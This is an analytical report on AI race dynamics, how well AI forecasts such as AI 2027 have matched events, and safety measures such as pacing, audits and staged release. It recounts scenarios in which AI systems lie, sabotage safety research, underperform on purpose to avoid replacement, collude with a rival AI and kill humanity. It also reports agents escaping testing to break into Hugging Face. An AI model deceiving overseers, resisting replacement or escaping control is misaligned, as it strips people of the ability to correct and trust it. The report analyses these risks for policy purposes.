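Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. In the second row of the table, two such teams both choose total safety, but the risk rises to 42 per cent if both know all the capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the average gain from cutting corners against the average loss.

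The risk is sometimes lower when teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, it is 67 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second.

AI companies today know a good deal about each other's abilities from public models and benchmarks, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. This doesn't make secrecy a good policy, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can undermine the trust teams need to agree to slow down. The result also covers only information about capability. Companies that could check each other's precautions might be able to reach an agreement that the teams in the model can't.

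The model also suggests that races will become more dangerous as AI takes over research. If dropping precautions speeds up a company by 12 per cent, skill will often matter more than that gain, so μ is high. If a company can go six times as fast by not checking its AI's work, μ is much lower and caution is much harder to maintain.

Closer competition has a similar effect. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it. In the race model, adding a third team to the case in the second row of the table raises the risk with full information from 42 to 53 per cent.

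Many people in the industry describe their situation this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals could overtake it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such statements show that people inside the companies see the problem. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a limit, since they give up little by calling for one.

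The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once, know exactly how risky their choice is, and get no warning before a disaster. Only one team wins, and the others get nothing beyond the value they place on that team winning. Real companies can change course after an accident and earn a great deal without being first. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing kinds of race, but not for estimating the risk from any actual race.

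### Races in *AI 2027* and the UK's "Take-Off" scenario

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and there are signs, none conclusive, that it is sabotaging research into its own safety. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 for research. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

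In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field and almost completely controls OpenBrain's computers. DeepCent's AI also has hidden goals, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 at humanity's expense. Their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030.

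In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, finds proof that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. The replacement is more transparent but a worse researcher, and the company loses its lead. The US government then transfers rival American companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. By February 2028, OpenBrain has a more trustworthy AI that is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

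Caution delays OpenBrain by months, not years. Agent-5 appears in November 2027 in the race ending, and the safer AI reaches its superhuman level about three months later. The extra chips make up for some of the lost speed, so a reader who doubts that the government would hand them over should expect a longer delay. The AI Futures Project does not recommend either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors later called for a verified slowdown lasting perhaps a decade.

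"Take-Off", the scenario with the most capable AI in the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, describes a similar race. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best AI, and China is close behind. Allied governments get limited access to new models after several months, and the public gets only models about six months behind the best. Officials dismiss safety concerns because of the race, and the AI hides that it has learned to resist human control. Each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work, but the AI gains control over critical systems.

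"Take-Off" and the race ending of *AI 2027* have so much in common, including a leaked memo and repairs that only appear to work, that they shouldn't count as independent support for each other. Their main difference is that "Take-Off" has no decision point. Officials can use it to test a policy against a race that is already under way, but it doesn't show what downsides another choice would have had, which *AI 2027* at least tries to do.

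In both scenarios, AI progress speeds up mainly because AI automates AI research, and this begins before the crucial safety decisions. The race explains why people ignore the warning signs and leave a dangerous AI in charge of the research. So neither scenario is a good example of neglected safety causing the takeoff.

### When neglect slows progress

Safety work often doesn't compete with capability, although every calculation so far has assumed that it does. A company can't leave an AI agent alone with its accounts if the agent sometimes invents figures or deletes files, however clever it is. Work that makes the agent follow instructions more reliably therefore also makes it more useful. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

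In the Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario, people trust AI and use it widely, partly because errors have become rare. More use brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and research.

Neglecting safety can also halt research. After OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI isolated one of the models and delayed some of its most advanced training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Such delays can easily cancel the 12 per cent gain from dropping safety work. A company working 12 per cent faster does 12 months' work in 10.7, so if accidents stop its research for more than about five and a half weeks a year, it would have gone faster by keeping its safety staff.

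Handing research to unchecked AI could also backfire. Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on capability research that might lead OpenBrain to replace it. Less dramatically, an AI could report a false improvement that other AI researchers then build on for weeks. The 6.6-fold gain from skipping human checks depends on nearly all the unchecked work being right. If a company has to throw away five of every six projects, most of that gain disappears.

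The argument works best for failures that are visible, happen early, and hurt the developer. A company will quickly fix an agent that loses customers' files. It has much less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people, such as attackers using its model to hack into a hospital. It may not notice an AI that does excellent work while hiding its real goals. In "Take-Off", AI makes very few errors and people adopt it quickly, yet the scenario has the lowest possible score for security.

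Commercial pressure is therefore likely to produce reliable AI sooner than AI with safe goals. A company that cuts research on reliability will probably lose sales and see projects stall, but it might see no drawback for years if it cuts research on hidden goals. Its fast progress in the meantime could persuade competitors to make the same cut.

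## How well scenarios and forecasts of AI have matched events

Some scenarios of AI progress are now old enough to compare with events, but scenarios are presented only as plausible, and no single event can refute that. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are also hard to check. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened, and that people who do well on short-term questions may do badly on AGI.

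### Measuring a story's pace

A detailed scenario contains dates and numbers that readers can check against events, and the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* with this in mind. The forecasters write down a concrete path, wait, and then check whether the world is roughly following it. If it is, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust their timelines to match.

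The *pace multiplier* is the time a scenario predicts for a gain divided by the time the gain actually takes. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, if a measure takes nine months to make a gain that the scenario predicted would take six, its multiplier is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published the first full grading in February and put the overall pace at roughly 65 per cent. The individual results varied widely:

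| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The same events could support an overall score from 58 to 84 per cent, depending on how the graders combine such results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They sensibly rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they are more sure how much compute there will be than how capable a given amount will make AI.

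Two of the measures show that a low score can have causes other than slow progress. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the group's 2025 model that matched the story's dates, it grew 1.04 times as fast. AI's contribution to software research was also behind pace, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that they overestimated it at the start. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for April of that year, so AI's contribution could have risen all year and still have made almost no progress along the story's path.

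*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier review by an outsider, was more favourable. It found that everything the story predicted would happen by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Events took six months to cover five months of the story, a pace of about 83 per cent, although these predictions were the easiest to get right.

A preliminary update by Lifland and Kokotajlo in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The August grading left out some old predictions about benchmarks and compute, so it doesn't measure quite the same things as the February grading.

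Lifland and colleagues also judged the story's chapter on mid-2026 to be less accurate than the one before. In the story, China has merged its AI projects by then, and OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Neither seems to have happened. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public.

In November, one measure moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. This is compatible with a pace below 1 on most other measures, because it concerns how far a single measure has got. The estimate is uncertain, and the graders had already changed their minds about this quantity once.

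### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Progress at 65 or 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027* does not necessarily mean its forecasters were wrong. The scenario was set close to their *mode*, or most likely year for AGI, and their *medians*, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, 10 per cent in 2030 and the rest in later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is in 2030.

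*AI 2027* has AI overtaking top human experts roughly 30 months after its publication. When the group published it in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Assuming a constant pace, Kokotajlo's median implied progress at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace, and Lifland's about 0.4 times. The scores so far fall within that range or slightly above it.

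Several newspapers missed this distinction, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains. They compared the old mode with a new median and reported that the forecasters had postponed the end of humanity. The medians did move later in 2025, but by less than those reports implied:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
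|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his forecast later partly because the group corrected its model and partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed programmers down. In spring 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. Both forecasters moved their dates earlier again in November because of METR's assessment.

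Forecasters who use evidence well still revise their forecasts, but their next revision should be about as likely to go one way as the other, because if they could predict its direction, they would already have made it. By that test, Lifland's early record is worse than his recent one. Between 2021 and April 2025 his median only moved earlier, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he was updating too slowly.

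Sarma and colleagues think the difference between forecasts of 2027 and 2030 matters little to decision-makers, because both are far earlier than the forecasts of 2050 or later that were common five years before. That is right for deciding whether to prepare at all, but less convincing for deciding when to legislate, since a law that takes two years to pass could be ready in time for 2030 but not for 2027.

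### A 4 per cent event

Even the most aggressive version of the group's August forecast had given the 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The miss could be chance, since about one in 25 independent forecasts of 4 per cent should come true, and METR's range was wide enough that the true factor may be lower. But a surprise of this size is still evidence against the model, because the speed-up from AI is central to it and the forecast covered only a few months.

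One likely reason is that the model's probabilities are calculated as if the model were right. Each simulation uses different parameter values but the same equations. Suppose a forecaster thinks the model has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and that the surprising outcome would have a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If the model gives that outcome a 3 per cent chance, the forecaster should give it (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 30) = 8.4 per cent, nearly three times as much.

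The forecasters made such allowances in August, but mostly in the wrong direction. Lifland moved his date for full coding automation later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model overconfident and cut its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of estimating the date agreed, although he had supplied the guesses that went into all three. Lifland had reason to be cautious, since adding time to the model's dates had seemed to work before. But an unknown error can make a forecast too slow as easily as too fast, so it would have been better to widen the range at both ends.

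People are often overconfident about AI. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. For a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with events up to October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

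| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
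| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, gives three reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. AI tends to follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 per cent, so a test can look far out of reach shortly before models start to master it. In mathematics, he had also expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

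Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. People who followed AI closely could therefore predict many benchmarks a year ahead. The worst errors in Todd's list involve longer periods or achievements with no earlier trend to extend.

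Todd's ranking of the groups is less reliable than his finding that most of them predicted progress that was too slow. Most of his questions depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so one surprise in that pace could make nearly all the forecasts wrong together. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will also look accurate when progress is fast, whether or not they had good reasons. Company leaders attract investment and staff by sounding optimistic, and they would have sounded much the same if AI had stalled. Only a period of slow progress would show whether they know more than the superforecasters or just have the opposite bias.

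### Breaks in the trend

Critics of trend-based forecasts say these forecasts fail when they matter most. *AI 2027* is open to this criticism because its first two years mostly continue existing trends, and the takeoff comes afterwards. Its accuracy about 2025 is therefore weak evidence for its predictions about 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo assume that a takeoff will happen and calculate when it would occur if progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

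Forecasters can also go wrong when no trend breaks, by extending the wrong one. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors came close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when they actually became 200 per cent more efficient. The low estimate came mainly from research on AlexNet, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30 per cent a year and 243-fold at 200 per cent, so this error outweighed everything the report got right.

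Defenders of trends can answer that forecasts based on judgement did worse. The AI researchers who expected no great mathematical result before 2054 were relying on judgement, and a forecaster who had extended the faster trend since 2024 would have beaten most of the people Todd scored. A trend is a good starting point for forecasting the next year or so, but it doesn't show how likely it is to break, so forecasters have to judge that themselves.

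### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI can affect its development. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a shared timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

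A warning can prevent the events it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to stop an AI race, the scenario would look wrong because they had acted on it. The AI Futures Project used to be unclear about whether its forecast dates allowed for such a slowdown. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

That condition covers self-defeating forecasts but not self-fulfilling ones. If investors put more money into AI because they read that AGI was near, AGI would come sooner, and the forecasters would seem to have had more foresight than they did. The effect is probably small for any single publication, since companies already had strong commercial reasons to build better AI. It could be larger for an expectation that the whole industry shares.

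### Forecasters who share assumptions

Forecasters may agree because they reached the same answer separately or because they learned it from each other. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models.

In 2024, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035. He has partly forgotten why, but thinks one cause was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo based one of his August estimates partly on the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

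Shared errors make a group of forecasters much less informative than its size suggests. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) equally accurate independent forecasters. Six forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 independent forecasters.

A common view can still be correct, especially if people share it because they have all seen the same good evidence. Superforecasters outside these networks did worse over the past 18 months, so being outside the field does not guarantee accuracy. Forecasters who know the field well but build their models from different assumptions would help most, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and other funders pay for this work.

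### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasts should focus on how fast AI capabilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful technology that, like electricity, changes the world only as people use it. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that people can shape the outcome at each of the many steps in between. They think this would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI.

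*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to compare thousands of pairs of opposing arguments by podcast guests about existential risk from AI. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. They disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, which later evidence can at least partly settle.

Some of that evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of *AI 2027*, also says the 2021 story could almost pass for a history of the years it described. The clearest errors in *AI 2027* so far likewise concern Chinese policy, corporate security and public attention. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI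 by 2027, fits the same pattern. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

Adoption has nevertheless been faster than most people expected. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point, according to Todd. AI has not had large effects on output so far, but it could still transform the economy, as electricity did even though it took decades to raise productivity.

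Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI that companies use in their own research. A developer can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries, so there is little delay between development and deployment. Fast progress could then continue inside a company while the economy looked normal. Their argument is more persuasive for jobs and public services, where a forecast of capability alone is a poor guide to when people will feel the effects.

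Their view is also harder to score. They describe its core as an account of how AI and society affect each other rather than a set of specific predictions, so readers can't calculate a pace multiplier for it. It would be unfair to count the measurable errors of *AI 2027* against it while giving a theory with fewer dates the benefit of the doubt.

### How much weight the probabilities can bear

The record supports some confidence in forecasts of AI's general direction. Compute, investment and broad benchmark trends have been fairly predictable a year ahead, and Sarma and colleagues rate compute and investment as much more robust signals than any specific date for AGI. The record supports far less confidence in exact probabilities. In the November update, six forecasters working from largely the same evidence gave chances of AGI before 2028 that ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. Probabilities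 for a whole scenario deserve even less trust, because they also depend on every step the writers chose to include.

A rough probability can be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if AI progress turns out to be fast. It is worth buying if the chance of fast progress is above 5 per cent. With an estimate of 40 per cent, it would be worth buying even if the estimate were four times too high. But if the estimate is 4 per cent and could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent, and the forecast is too imprecise to show whether to buy it.

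## What each scenario asks of safety work

Planners can work out what fast progress would require without knowing how likely it is. Rapid progress gives governments and safety researchers little time to prepare, and a sudden jump gives them little warning. When progress is uneven, protections can arrive after the dangerous capabilities they are meant to guard against. When developers drop their constraints, they lack a reason to be careful.

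### Rapid progress: too little time

If legislators take two years to pass a law, they have written it for AI that is two years out of date. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at double the old pace, and at that rate two years would bring as much progress as four years did before. Work on measures that take a long time to set up therefore has to start before anyone is sure they are needed.

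*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if that proves necessary. This costs little and doesn't slow AI down. In a rapid scenario, though, a government would still have to notice the need and pass a law in time, so the approach works better if legislators also grant some powers in advance.

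The US government can already act quickly to block model releases. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly does this to new frontier models, on criteria it has not specified. Companies can't prepare a model to meet unknown criteria. Blocking a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, where rapid progress would begin.

Security is another early priority. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model without paying to build it, so a company with a six-month lead could lose all of it in a day. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes American companies as far from secure against a hostile state, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that they would probably need help to become secure.

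AI could do much of the safety research, and in a fast takeoff it would have to. If a safety problem needs 20 more years of work at today's pace and takeoff lasts two years, research on it must go ten times as fast. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could learn to align superintelligence even in a decade. He thinks it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years if they were honest. But a dishonest AI might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. Companies therefore need ways to check safety research done by AI before they rely on it.

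### Uneven progress: the right order

Developers can give defenders early access to new models to shorten the dangerous period before defences catch up with attacks. Governments can help get security fixes installed on users' computers.

A general capability score is a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs. If a model is excellent at hacking and poor at biology, a company that restricted its use in both fields equally would hinder biologists for little benefit and leave hackers too much freedom. Developers need a separate test for each dangerous domain, and the strictest safeguards in the domains where the model is most capable.

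Tests also have to allow for unreliability. An AI that succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attacks has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Likewise, a hospital whose defensive AI stops 95 per cent of attacks has a 92 per cent chance of letting at least one of 50 through. A skill can therefore be dangerous when used for attack long before it is reliable enough for defence.

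AI is also uneven at safety research. It should help most with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as searching for instructions that make a model misbehave or proving that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. It is weaker at deciding which dangers matter. Safety teams can give AI the checkable work and move people to questions that need judgement. They should be careful how they measure output, because a team that counts finished experiments will drift towards whatever AI does fastest.

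### Jumps: too little warning

Many safety rules come from studying accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how the EU applies this approach to AI by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. It warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. Such reports are most useful when small failures come before large ones, but after a jump in ability, the first serious incident may already be a disaster.

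A safety margin can work even when a jump comes without warning. A company that wanted its safeguards to withstand a jump the size of Claude Mythos Preview's would have to design them for the AI it expected seven months later, or 13 months later to cover the top of Epoch AI's range. The drawback is that it would have to maintain this margin every year, including years without a jump.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users before extending access, which limits the harm from surprises. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 uses. A thousand laboratory tests have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while 50,000 uses in a first stage have a 99 per cent chance. But staged release can't prevent harm that a model does before the first stage, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face.

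Outsiders therefore need to see unreleased models. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors roughly the same access as employees. It also proposes that companies use a model in their research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it to build the next one, so outsiders would see a jump before it could contribute to further progress.

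### Dropped constraints: too little reason to be careful

Warnings about danger don't remove a company's reasons to cut safety work in a close race. Removing them requires that the company gain less from the cuts or be more confident that its rivals aren't making them.

Suppose breaking a safety rule is worth $1 billion to a company and auditors catch one breach in five. The penalty must exceed $5 billion to make obeying the rule more profitable than breaking it. If legal protection for employees who report breaches raises the detection rate to one in two, a penalty over $2 billion is enough. Even a huge fine may not deter a company that expects the winner of the race to be too powerful to punish.

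Rules are easier to enforce if auditors don't have to judge a researcher's intentions. If the law required companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety, they could relabel some of their capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would instead make them publish the results of that work and most of the code. A company that used the compute to improve capabilities would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

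Agreements between countries need similar checks. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In response, the think tank IFP recommended using existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

### Measures by scenario

The ratings below are judgements about how much each measure would help if that scenario came true.

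| Measure | Rapid | Uneven | Jump | Dropped constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | High: a theft can erase a lead in a day | High: thieves can remove safeguards from a dangerous skill | High: a thief gets the whole jump | Medium: theft makes the race closer |
| AI help with safety research | High: people are too slow | Medium: AI does only some of it well | Medium: older AI may misjudge a much stronger model | Low: companies lack the will to use the results |
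| Tests by domain | Medium: results soon go out of date | High: averages hide dangerous skills | Medium: tests detect a jump but don't predict it | Low, unless outsiders run them |
| Early access for defenders | Medium: new attacks keep coming | High: attack may improve first | High: defenders have had no time to prepare | Medium: companies may skip it to launch sooner |
| Staged release | Medium: each stage has to be short | Medium: users find unexpected weaknesses | High: a surprise harms fewer people | Low, without a legal duty |
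| Outside access to internal models | High: public models are far behind | Medium: auditors can see which skills are ahead | High: outsiders have no other early view | High: auditors can catch broken promises |
| Pacing | High: every other measure gets more time | Mixed: danger starts later but lasts longer | Medium: steps can be smaller, but unused chips may pile up | High if verified: haste brings less reward |

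### Conflicts between priorities

A developer worried about theft will want to restrict access to its best model, while one worried about surprises will want many people to try it. Each release also gives rivals a chance to *distil* the model by training their own on its answers. But if the developer keeps the model secret, the public may not learn what it can do until it leaks or a competitor matches it.

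Giving outsiders access to a model without giving them a copy avoids part of this conflict. Auditors can test it on the company's computers, and selected defenders can send it requests over a monitored connection, while the weights stay secure. Distillation is harder to prevent because it requires only the model's answers, which can be used to train another model.

Similarly, companies that must publish all their safety research may keep their best methods out of the experiments, so the results may not apply to their real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with 5 per cent of compute and allowing exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Regulators could raise the share to 25 per cent once the system works.

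The nine-month rule would also deny safety researchers the best AI assistants when they had the least time. Regulators could exempt safety work, but companies would then have an incentive to label other research as safety work.

### The case for an early, gradual takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the safest path is for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. A slow takeoff that started later would be better still, because people would have more time before it. Defenders of the early path think a later start would make a slow takeoff less likely.

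The argument assumes that a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one. This is fairly convincing because researchers could use each generation of AI to help check the next, and governments could respond to problems as they appeared. But a gradual takeoff would also give more developers, including careless ones, time to build powerful AI. And even if progress were gradual, a generation that learned to hide its goals could approve a successor that shared them.

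The argument also assumes that starting early makes takeoff more gradual. One reason is that developers have fewer spare chips now than they might have later, so a new discovery is less likely to bring a sudden jump. AI companies' current shortage of chips supports this. A second reason is that coordination should be easier while a handful of cautious Western companies lead the field. This reason has weakened, because the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are only about four to eight months behind in raw capability. Companies can also hurry the start of takeoff but have limited control over its speed. If the feedback loop in AI research is strong, starting early may bring the explosion forward without making it more gradual.

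Even if hurrying did make takeoff slower, it would leave less time before takeoff. Suppose it brought takeoff forward by 12 months and made it four months longer. Hurrying would then be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff was worth more than three months before it. That could well be true for safety research, because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves. It might not be true for security or legislation, which need long preparation.

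The early stages of AI progress must also be survivable, which requires developers to notice danger and stop. Parrack reports that OpenAI cancelled a release and had to pause its work after its agents misbehaved in 2026. Companies can evidently stop for weeks or months, but OpenAI's agents had already done damage by the time it paused.

Once takeoff has begun, developers can no longer trade earlier time for more time during takeoff. If time during takeoff is especially valuable, the argument for starting early then becomes an argument that developers should pace progress to make takeoff last longer. METR's evidence suggests that takeoff may already have begun.

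### How pacing could work

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project describes three rules that would do this, plus a temporary pause to use while the government prepares them:

| Rule | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause: all compute goes to serving customers | How the company uses its chips | The company can prepare data for later training |
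| Minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | The same, plus whether it publishes the research | Most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Age limit: only AI at least nine months old can help with research | Which models researchers use, and for what | Exemptions for safety work are easy to exploit |
| Risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Forecasts by independent assessors | Companies and politicians can put pressure on the assessors |

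The age limit should appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development. If they are right, nine-month-old AI is nearly as good as the latest, so the rule would slow research only a little. It would slow research most if progress would otherwise be very fast.

The risk ceiling comes closest to the real goal, because a company could go faster if it found a safer method. But the suggested ceiling is very high. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is high, and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It offers the figure as what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. By comparison, it thinks a full-speed takeoff would carry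 a 75 per cent risk.

All the group's members would start aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate coding, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all support trying a milder version immediately.

### The September statements and antitrust law

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders from four of the biggest AI developers endorsed slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up, though progress would still seem fast. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

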